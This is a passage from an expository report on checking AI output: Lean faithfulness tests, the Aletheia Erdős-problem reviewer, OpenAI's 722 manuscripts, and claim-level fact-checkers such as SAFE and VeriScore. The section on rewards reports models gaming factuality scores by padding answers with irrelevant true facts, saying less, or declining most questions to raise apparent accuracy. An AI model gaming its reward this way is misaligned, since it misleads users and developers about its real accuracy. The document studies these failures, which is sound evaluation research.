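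*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) includes a test of how firm these judgements are, using problems that should have a single answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the translation is probably wrong. For example, a problem may ask for the largest number with some property, while the Lean version accepts any number with that property. Gemini 3.7 Flash and a GPT model judged 225 suspect statements, and both called 17 of them faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers to a problem with only one, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The reversals may have been right, since the challenge contained relevant evidence. If so, the models had missed the fault until they were given the result of a mechanical test. The researchers did not challenge the models on any faithful statements to see whether they would reverse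 correct verdicts too.

### Testing a translation with numbers

In *Beyond LLM Judge* (October 2026), Mei and Douglas added mechanical tests to the language-model comparison. They were translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference collection of formulas, into Lean. Their method has three parts, any of which can block a statement.

The first part uses language models in two ways. GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original or any comments in the code, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the original. The translation of the faulty Goldbach line would contain the phrase "if both are prime", which would reveal the error.

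The second part is a numerical check. A program converts both sides of a formula into functions that a numerical library can evaluate, picks points at which the formula should be true, and compares the values. One formula in the collection is

Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. At s = 1/2, both sides equal about 3.14. If a translation dropped the π inside the sine, the right side would be about 6.55, and the check would fail.

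The third part looks for vacuous statements, which are true for reasons that make them worthless. One test tries to prove the theorem with Lean's most trivial methods. Another replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary, unrelated one and reruns the finished proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction.

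This happened with a formula about the points where the Fresnel integral equals zero, which are complex numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The source lists these points by absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because some points have real parts as close to zero as one likes, so none can come first. Lean accepted a proof and every language-model judge in the study accepted the translation; only the vacuity check found the contradiction.

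The same check would miss the Goldbach mistake, because the fault there is in the conclusion, not the assumptions. The numerical check wouldn't help either, since the faulty statement is true.

### How many wrong translations got through

Mei and Douglas compared their method with single language models on three sets of statements already labeled as right or wrong translations. They report the share of accepted statements that were wrong. The catch and keep rates below follow from their counts.

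| Test set | Checker | Wrong among accepted | Catch rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | Mei and Douglas | 4.8% | 98% | 55% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 90% | 82% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 75% | 88% |
| Graduate problems | Mei and Douglas | 1.9% | 97% | 62% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 91% | 89% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.2% | 77% | 97% |
| Undergraduate problems | Mei and Douglas | 9.2% | 93% | 85% |
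| | GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 87% | 92% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 78% | 99% |

Their method let the fewest wrong statements through on every set, but it also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.5 on its own had higher balanced accuracy on all three. Mei and Douglas accept this trade-off because later users will build on the library, and because other agents and human experts can review the rejected statements. The special-functions set somewhat favours their method, as it includes deliberate errors modelled on past mistakes in their project.

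The mechanical checks contribute less to the improvement than they appear to in the table. Of the statements labelled wrong that the full method flagged, the language-model part had already flagged all but one in the graduate set and all but three in the undergraduate set. Most of the gain over GPT-5.5 on those two sets therefore seems to come from translating the statement back into English.

The numerical check was more useful for finding mistakes in the test itself. In the graduate set, it flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and expert review found a real defect in all of them. Many were faithful translations of false originals. One original claimed that a certain error is never larger than C|z|² for some fixed number C. For the exponential function, the error in one case is exactly |z|, so C would have to be at least 100 at z = 0.01 and at least 1,000 at z = 0.001, growing without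 limit as z approaches 0. The translation accurately reproduced this false claim, and every language-model judge had accepted it.

Because of such defects, the keep rates above understate how well the method performed on the graduate set, where more than half of its apparent false alarms were real problems. The experts reviewed only flagged statements, so the number of defects that every check missed is unknown.

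Both mechanical checks have large gaps:

- The numerical check can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums.
- It can miss a Lean statement that covers too few cases, or one that fails only at isolated points the program didn't sample.
- The test that swaps the conclusion needs a finished proof, which the graduate and undergraduate sets did not have.

On 617 statements from research projects, the numerical check raised only 12 flags, 8 of them for real defects. The language-model part raised 367 flags, 143 of them false alarms. So for research mathematics, the method still depends mostly on language models and human reviewers.

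At the time of the study, 1,142 statements in the formula library had complete Lean proofs, but only 641 had passed the checks on their meaning. Lean had therefore accepted at least 501 proofs of statements that might not match their source.

### A language model as the reviewer

A language model can also review a proof directly, without translating it into Lean. Far more mathematics can be checked this way, but unlike Lean, the reviewer can miss an invalid step.

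*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published count. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and its built-in reviewer filtered them before any person read them.

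| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the reviewer considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct proofs | 63 |
| Correct proofs that answered the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed even after the review. Nobody graded the 488 answers that never reached the mathematicians, so the reviewer's catch rate is unknown, but it was at most about 78%. That would be the rate if all 488 were wrong and the reviewer had stopped every one, because it would then have caught 488 of 625 wrong answers.

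Even with a catch rate of 78%, which would be respectable for many tasks, the review left more wrong answers than right ones because so few attempts at open problems succeed. Under the same generous assumption, there were 63 right answers and 625 wrong ones before the review, and 63 right and 137 wrong after it, so the odds that an answer was right rose from about 1 to 10 to about 1 to 2. The filter still saved a great deal of work, since the team could not have read 700 attempted proofs. Later models prove much harder theorems than Aletheia did in 2025, and their reviewers may be better too.

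Another 50 answers were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask. In most cases, Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom's website uses. Other problems contained copying mistakes or omissions that made them too easy. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a mistake in Erdős's paper, so even a perfect comparison between the website and the answer would not have revealed the error.

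Feng and colleagues point out that Lean would not have solved this difficulty, since an expert would still have to decide whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. Lean would also have restricted Aletheia to the small part of the research literature that has been formalized. The same difficulty arose with an Erdős problem that did get a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording of the problem was vague, and that the first AI solution settled one reading, though no one knew whether Erdős had meant it. People on the site's forum agreed on the intended reading, and GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument to cover it.

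Of Aletheia's 13 useful answers, 5 appeared to be new, 3 repeated existing solutions, and 5 pointed to a published solution. The team had counted 9 new solutions before it searched the literature further and consulted outside experts. This search took the experts longer than checking the proofs. They judged that none of the 5 new solutions would merit a research paper by itself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

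On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Specialists would need years to referee them all in the normal way, so it matters a lot how many come with a Lean proof, which software can check.

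Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of 700 AI-generated mathematical works have Lean proofs. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It had set a higher standard in August, when it released ten results from another model, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of those proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

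The warning proved justified on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. An unchecked mistake in one paper can spread quickly to others that build on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs and corrected claims among the changes.

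A Lean proof would not necessarily have exposed the sign error in the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this valid proof of a true theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

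Bastounis and colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, announced in September. At one point, the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different method. They found other differences too, and conclude that the Lean code gives no assurance about the written argument, though they don't claim that the argument is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

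This mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, as long as the Lean statement is faithful. It matters more to mathematicians who want to reuse a paper's methods, because they may be relying on a step that no program has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often ordinary papers are mistranslated.

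Independent checks of the 722 manuscripts have so far been piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked through thirty in his own field. Infobae reports that he considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

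Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that figure includes only the mistakes found on the first day. OpenAI also selected which results to publish, so the manuscripts can't be compared directly with Aletheia's 200 answers, most of which were wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

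## SAFE: splitting long answers into claims and searching for each

An ordinary answer can be partly right, unlike a proof, which one invalid step can invalidate. The same sentence can be right about a woman's birthplace and wrong about her career, and a single verdict on the whole text would hide that. Most checkers of long answers therefore split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. One of the best known is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It extends an earlier method called FActScore.

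### FActScore and its biographies

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, which freelancers could correct. A second group compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a system's score is the average over its biographies, leaving out refusals.

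InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Judging whole sentences would have been much cruder, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since it cited a source for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

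Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a search program finds Wikipedia passages, and a language model decides whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

That figure compares averages, and wrong verdicts can cancel out. Suppose 58 of 100 claims are supported, and a checker wrongly accepts 10 of the others and wrongly rejects 10 of the supported ones. It reports the correct 58% but catches only 32 of the 42 errors. Min and colleagues ran into this problem. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small model with 7 billion parameters, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so the scores it gave were too high. When the researchers combined the small model with a second test, its errors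 were more balanced, and it estimated ChatGPT's own score at 58.7%, which was almost exactly right. A checker can therefore rank models well and still be poor at identifying which sentences in an answer are false.

### SAFE, step by step

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are easy to check because one source covers most of what an answer should contain. To check answers on any subject, Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). According to DailyAI, they had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 test questions on 38 topics, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to run the checks.

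Consider a made-up answer to the question "Who was Marie Curie?":

"Marie Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw, now the capital of Poland. She moved to Paris in 1895 and married Pierre Curie. She is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences."

SAFE first has the language model split the answer into claims, one of which is "She moved to Paris in 1895". Nobody could look that up without knowing who "she" is, so in the second step the model replaces vague references with names. In the third, it drops claims that don't help to answer the question, such as the remark about Poland's capital, which is true but is about Warsaw.

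The model then writes a search query for each remaining claim, reads the results, and can search again before it decides whether the claim is supported. A first query about Curie, Paris and 1895 might return pages about her wedding, which took place that year. A second query about when she moved to Paris would return 1891.

| Claim after splitting and rewording | Relevant? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
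| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Yes | Born 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes | Born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Warsaw is now the capital of Poland. | No | No search | Dropped |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1895. | Yes | Moved in 1891 | Not supported |
| Marie Curie married Pierre Curie. | Yes | Married in 1895 | Supported |
| Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. | Yes | Physics 1903, chemistry 1911 | Supported |

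The answer has four claims rated "supported" and one rated "not supported." The second label covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the search found nothing useful, so the verdict depends heavily on the search results.

The relevance step can also remove too many claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called VeriScore, whose developers argued that SAFE was discarding many claims it could have checked. VeriScore has no relevance step and extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewording step.

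### How splitting can change the meaning

The last sentence about Curie is true because of its final words. If the model shortens the claim to "Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes", a search will turn up Linus Pauling, who won for chemistry and for peace. SAFE would then count an error that isn't in the original answer.

The opposite mistake, leaving out information, can hide a real error. Suppose an answer claims that Curie won her 1911 prize while living in Poland. Splitting could produce two claims, that she won a prize in 1911 and that she lived in Poland. Both are true, since she grew up there, but the original sentence is false because she was living in France by 1911. Searching for each claim separately wouldn't reveal the error. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) lists both dangers, adding information that the text didn't contain and omitting claims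 that it did.

Splitting answers too little also causes errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

Missing context is harder to define, because almost any claim could include more of it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulation, which leaves out the area of regulation. A checker might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and reject the claim, although those views don't contradict the original sentence. The researchers propose testing whether an omission matters by adding the missing context and seeing if the verdict changes.

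Two newer methods try to keep claims short without losing their context. *DnDScore* (2024) gives the checker both the short claim to verify and a fuller version that includes the surrounding context. *TriQua* (2026) stores a basic fact, such as "Curie won Nobel Prizes", with its qualifiers attached. In the *TriQua* comparison, VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand on their own, but they followed from the original text less often. Rewording a claim to stand alone gives the model more chances to change its meaning.

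For *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers about animal health, researchers read 120 randomly chosen passages and the claims made from them. They found splitting errors in 11 (9%), five of which were slight changes of meaning. Correcting the 11 by hand moved their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 passages. Splitting errors therefore hardly affected the average score in that test, though their effect on an individual answer can be larger.

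### Rewarding detail with F1@K

The share of supported claims takes no account of how much an answer covers. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which every claim could be right, but which never explains how she became queen after her exclusion from the succession. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a number K, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then

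precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With S = 40, N = 10 and K = 64, precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and recall is 40/64, or 0.625. F1@64 is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70. Supported claims beyond the 64th would not raise recall.

The result depends a great deal on K. Here is the same answer next to two hypothetical ones:

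| Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The second answer scores higher than the first when K is 64, despite having four times as many errors, but clearly lower when K is 40. Developers often set K to the median number of claims in a group of models' answers, so a model's score can change when a model that makes more claims joins the group. Amatya and colleagues found that this alone could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Reporting S and N as well is better because readers can then decide how many errors they would accept for more detail.

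### Did SAFE outperform people?

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human ratings of roughly 16,000 claims. SAFE and the human raters agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the human raters. Wei and colleagues concluded that language-model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

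If the sample is typical, SAFE was right and the human raters were wrong on about 21% of all claims (76% of the 28% on which they disagreed), while the raters were right and SAFE was wrong on at most 7%. These estimates leave out every claim that both got wrong, because the sample included only disagreements. The sample is also small, so SAFE could plausibly have been right in anywhere from 67% to 84% of all disagreements.

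Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" here might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared the label to calling 1985 chess programs superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that a fair test would need expert fact-checkers, and that the raters' qualifications, pay and procedure matter.

The ratings probably came from the FActScore study, whose biographies contain about 17,000 claims, based on its published averages. If so, the raters were freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour and judged claims against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Carelessness would not explain their results well, because two freelancers who labelled the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system had written the biography. If each had made independent mistakes on 21% of claims, they would have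 agreed only about two thirds of the time.

The freelancers' shared reliance on Wikipedia is a better explanation. If a true claim is missing from Wikipedia, two careful freelancers would both mark it "not supported", while SAFE could find a newspaper article that supports it. When Amatya and colleagues later rechecked biography claims with passages from the person's Wikipedia article, the passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of SAFE's advantage therefore probably came from having access to more sources. That access is useful for checking whether a claim is true, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 weighed evidence better than a person would.

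Independent evidence also indicates that ordinary raters are a weak standard. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested language-model judges that could use outside tools to check long factual answers. The judges agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did, and the researchers suggest time limits and fatigue as reasons. They also cite earlier work in which people noticed fewer factual errors in confident-sounding answers. Neither experiment included professional fact-checkers with the same access to the web.

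### When the checker becomes the reward

A program that scores answers cheaply can also train the model that writes them, by the same method that taught the X-ray agent which specialist to trust. The researchers in that experiment already knew the correct answers. But when a fact-checker supplies the reward, the model learns to produce whatever the checker rewards, including things its developers didn't want.

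Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe two ways a model can raise its score without giving a better answer. An answer with a single correct claim has perfect precision, so a model can improve its score by saying less. A model can also pad its answers with safe facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. At the extreme, a model could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question and score very well on both precision and detail.

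Their reward has a term for each problem. If VeriScore finds F supported claims out of T in total, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is close to precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

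Suppose one answer contains five claims, all supported, and another contains 50 claims, 40 of them supported. On the first term alone, the short answer scores higher, with 5/6 (0.83) against 40/51 (0.78). If the judge prefers only the longer answer and μ is 0.1, the longer answer scores higher, with 0.88 against 0.83.

Speed was also a problem. The standard version of VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, far too long for training that needs thousands of scores. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions:

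| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

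The second reward in the table did best on the usual measures, with the highest precision and plenty of detail. However, a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time, and the researchers found that the model trained with it had learned to add general statements of little relevance. For their main model, they chose the reward that combined precision and preference, without a separate reward for detail.

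Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed in this experiment. The answers lost detail earlier, when the researchers trained the model on examples chosen for their precision and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Even in the main model's answers, almost a third of claims were unsupported.

VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the result. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, training will encourage such claims and the evaluation will count them as correct. Chen and colleagues used different language models inside the two versions of VeriScore, which reduces this risk, but models from different developers often share errors. No human raters checked the results.

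### Padding and refusals in later tests

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method. None substantially improved on the original model in a common set of tests. With the reward from Chen and colleagues, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, compared with gains of about 20 points in the original study. But Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so their experiment doesn't refute the published result.

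Their analysis of padding is more informative. The model trained with this reward included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The preference term did little to stop this. It added about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, and removing it made no measurable difference. This may be partly because the judge compares whole answers, so a good answer with a few irrelevant facts can still win.

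About two fifths of the long answers from the other methods contained similar padding, so this reward did not create the problem. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the count, measured precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were actually irrelevant.

Other approaches penalise length directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a checklist of facts that the researchers prepare before training. A length penalty discourages padding but also encourages very short answers, so the other parts of the reward have to offset that.

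A model can go further and refuse to answer. KnowRL, another of the five methods, is for short questions. Its reward includes a FActScore check of the model's reasoning, and it also gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds. The incentive is sensible if a wrong answer would do harm, but it can make progress look better than it is. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's published model on 500 hard questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the original paper, but it declined 93% of the questions. It got two right out of about 35 attempted, while the original model got nine right out of about 449.

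### Factual errors in OpenAI's system cards

AI companies publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks, when they release it. Some of them include counts of factual errors. For GPT-5, which appeared in August 2025, OpenAI published three figures from real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on for the models:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Right claims per answer |
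|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5's main version made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it also gave about one fewer correct claim per answer (last column), so some of the improvement may have come from saying less. The thinking version made far fewer errors than o3 and gave only half a correct claim less per answer.

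OpenAI used a harder test in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, then measured how often new answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

This selection favours new models because the conversations were chosen for an older model's failures. A different model would probably repeat fewer of those particular errors even if it made just as many overall. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.5, the comparison is unfair to it. The overall error rate is a better measure of progress, and it improved only slightly. Users also can't report errors they don't notice.

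OpenAI does not describe the grader in that part of the card, so readers can't tell whether it searched the web or how often it agreed with people. In a separate forecast of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in use, the company acknowledges that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. Such fabrications were very rare in the forecast, so most of the flags could be false alarms, as they are for citation checkers.

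Tests of similar graders give mixed results. Two of the researchers in the study by Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims without knowing the verdicts of VeriScore, one such grader. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures imply that VeriScore caught about 94% of the false claims in that sample and accepted about 80% of the correct ones. It probably rejected the other correct claims because its search had found no support for them.

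*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports lower agreement on scientific claims. VeriScore matched human judgements 69% of the time, even though the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results. An evaluator in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also agreed with researchers on 69% of claims, but it erred in the other direction, accepting a claim that they did not consider fully supported in 85% of the disagreements. It judged claims with their citations attached, so it always had a source that looked relevant.

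A grader that rejects correct claims inflates the published error rate, and one that accepts wrong claims lowers it. A grader that accepted only 80% of correct claims, as VeriScore did, would report about 20% errors even in a flawless answer. OpenAI's grader found only 4.5% errors in GPT-5's answers, so it can't have been that strict, but it could have been too lenient. The true error rate could be 4.5% if the grader caught every wrong claim, or 9% if it caught half.

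## Checking news claims against evidence from the web

SAFE works best when reliable pages already cover a subject, as they do for Marie Curie. News is harder to check because when a checker finds no evidence for an event in a generated report, it can't easily determine whether the event never happened or is too recent or too local to have much coverage.

### Ninety-two invented news stories

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested whether language models could catch errors in news stories that they or another model had written. The researchers, at Brandeis University, had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 stories from prompts containing false claims. Some prompts described impossible events, such as Kobe Bryant's return to the Los Angeles Lakers four years after his death. Others described unlikely events, such as a volcanic eruption in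 Massachusetts. The rest described real events with the wrong date, place or people, such as the 2024 Australian Open women's final taking place on 20 January instead of 27 January.

The researchers split the stories into 1,337 claims by hand, which avoided the errors that automatic splitting can introduce. They searched the web to find out which claims were true. GPT-4o and GLM-4 then judged both the whole stories and the separate claims, and could decline to give a verdict.

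Every story contained errors, so a perfect checker would have rejected them all. GPT-4o rejected 36 of its own 47 stories and 37 of GLM-4's 45. It accepted nine of its own but only two of GLM-4's, while GLM-4 accepted ten of its own and eight of GPT-4o's. These numbers are small, but they fit the pattern of shared errors. Whatever leads a model to generate a false detail may also lead it to accept that detail when checking.

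### Local news and lasting facts

GPT-4o gave a correct verdict with sound reasons on 61% of the claims in its national and international stories, but on only 20% of the claims in its local stories. GLM-4 had a similar gap on its own stories, at 58% and 26%. In most of the other cases, the models gave no verdict.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more about national events than local ones. Local falsehoods may also be harder to contradict, because few web pages record that an event did not happen. Bryant's death rules out his return to basketball, but it would be harder to find evidence against a generated story that announced a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, on 15 July 2024.

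The researchers also compared lasting facts, such as the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka's nationality, with events, such as a match on a given date. In one run, each model answered five times with some randomness, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o's verdicts were correct for 80% of the lasting facts in its own stories and 36% of the events. In another run, it answered once with minimum randomness and was correct for 51% of the lasting facts and 49% of the events.

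Yao and colleagues think randomness helps with lasting facts and hurts with events. This is hard to accept because GPT-4o's overall accuracy was almost the same in both runs (48% and 49%). If someone had mixed up the two kinds of claim in the low-randomness run, accuracy on each kind would also have been close to the overall average. Lasting facts are probably easier to check, but the experiment leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

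### More verdicts, and more wrong ones

The researchers repeated the test with Google search results for the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories. A program used each claim as a search query and gave GPT-4o up to five results, as short snippets rather than full pages.

| Claims | GPT-4o's verdict | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (165) | True | 143 | 112 |
| | False | 4 | 24 |
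| | None | 18 | 29 |
| False (532) | True | 29 | 68 |
| | False | 206 | 381 |
| | None | 297 | 83 |

Without search, GPT-4o did much better on true claims than on false ones, mainly because it gave no verdict on more than half of the false ones. With search, the share of false claims it judged false rose from 39% to 72%, but the share of true claims it judged true fell from 87% to 68%. Claims without a verdict are included in the totals for these percentages.

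Whether search helps depends on what happens to the claims without a verdict. An editor who removed only the claims GPT-4o had rejected would have removed 381 false claims with search and 206 without it. But an editor who published only the claims it had confirmed would have done better without search, because 17% of the 172 claims confirmed without search were false, compared with 38% of the 180 confirmed with it.

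Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts made with search to irrelevant results, 10 to a lack of results, and 27 to faulty reasoning. In one case of faulty reasoning, GPT-4o first rejected as false the claim that Sabalenka was the second seed at the Australian Open. It then cited a page that ranked her second, explained that ranking and seeding usually match, and concluded that the claim was accurate.

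The search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right. The researchers think the empty results may have prompted it to guess "false", which would usually be right in a set where three quarters of the claims were false. Guessing this way would produce many false alarms in an ordinary newspaper. GPT-4o also made up some of its explanations. For example, it rejected a quotation attributed to Watertown's town manager and credited it to the president of the town council instead, though no search result supported the correction.

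GPT-4o is an old model, and current assistants can search repeatedly and open full pages. Later tests suggest that search helps a lot when it finds relevant pages, as in *CommunityFact*, but poor search results can mislead even a much newer model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

### PolitiFact claims and a database of past verdicts

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones.

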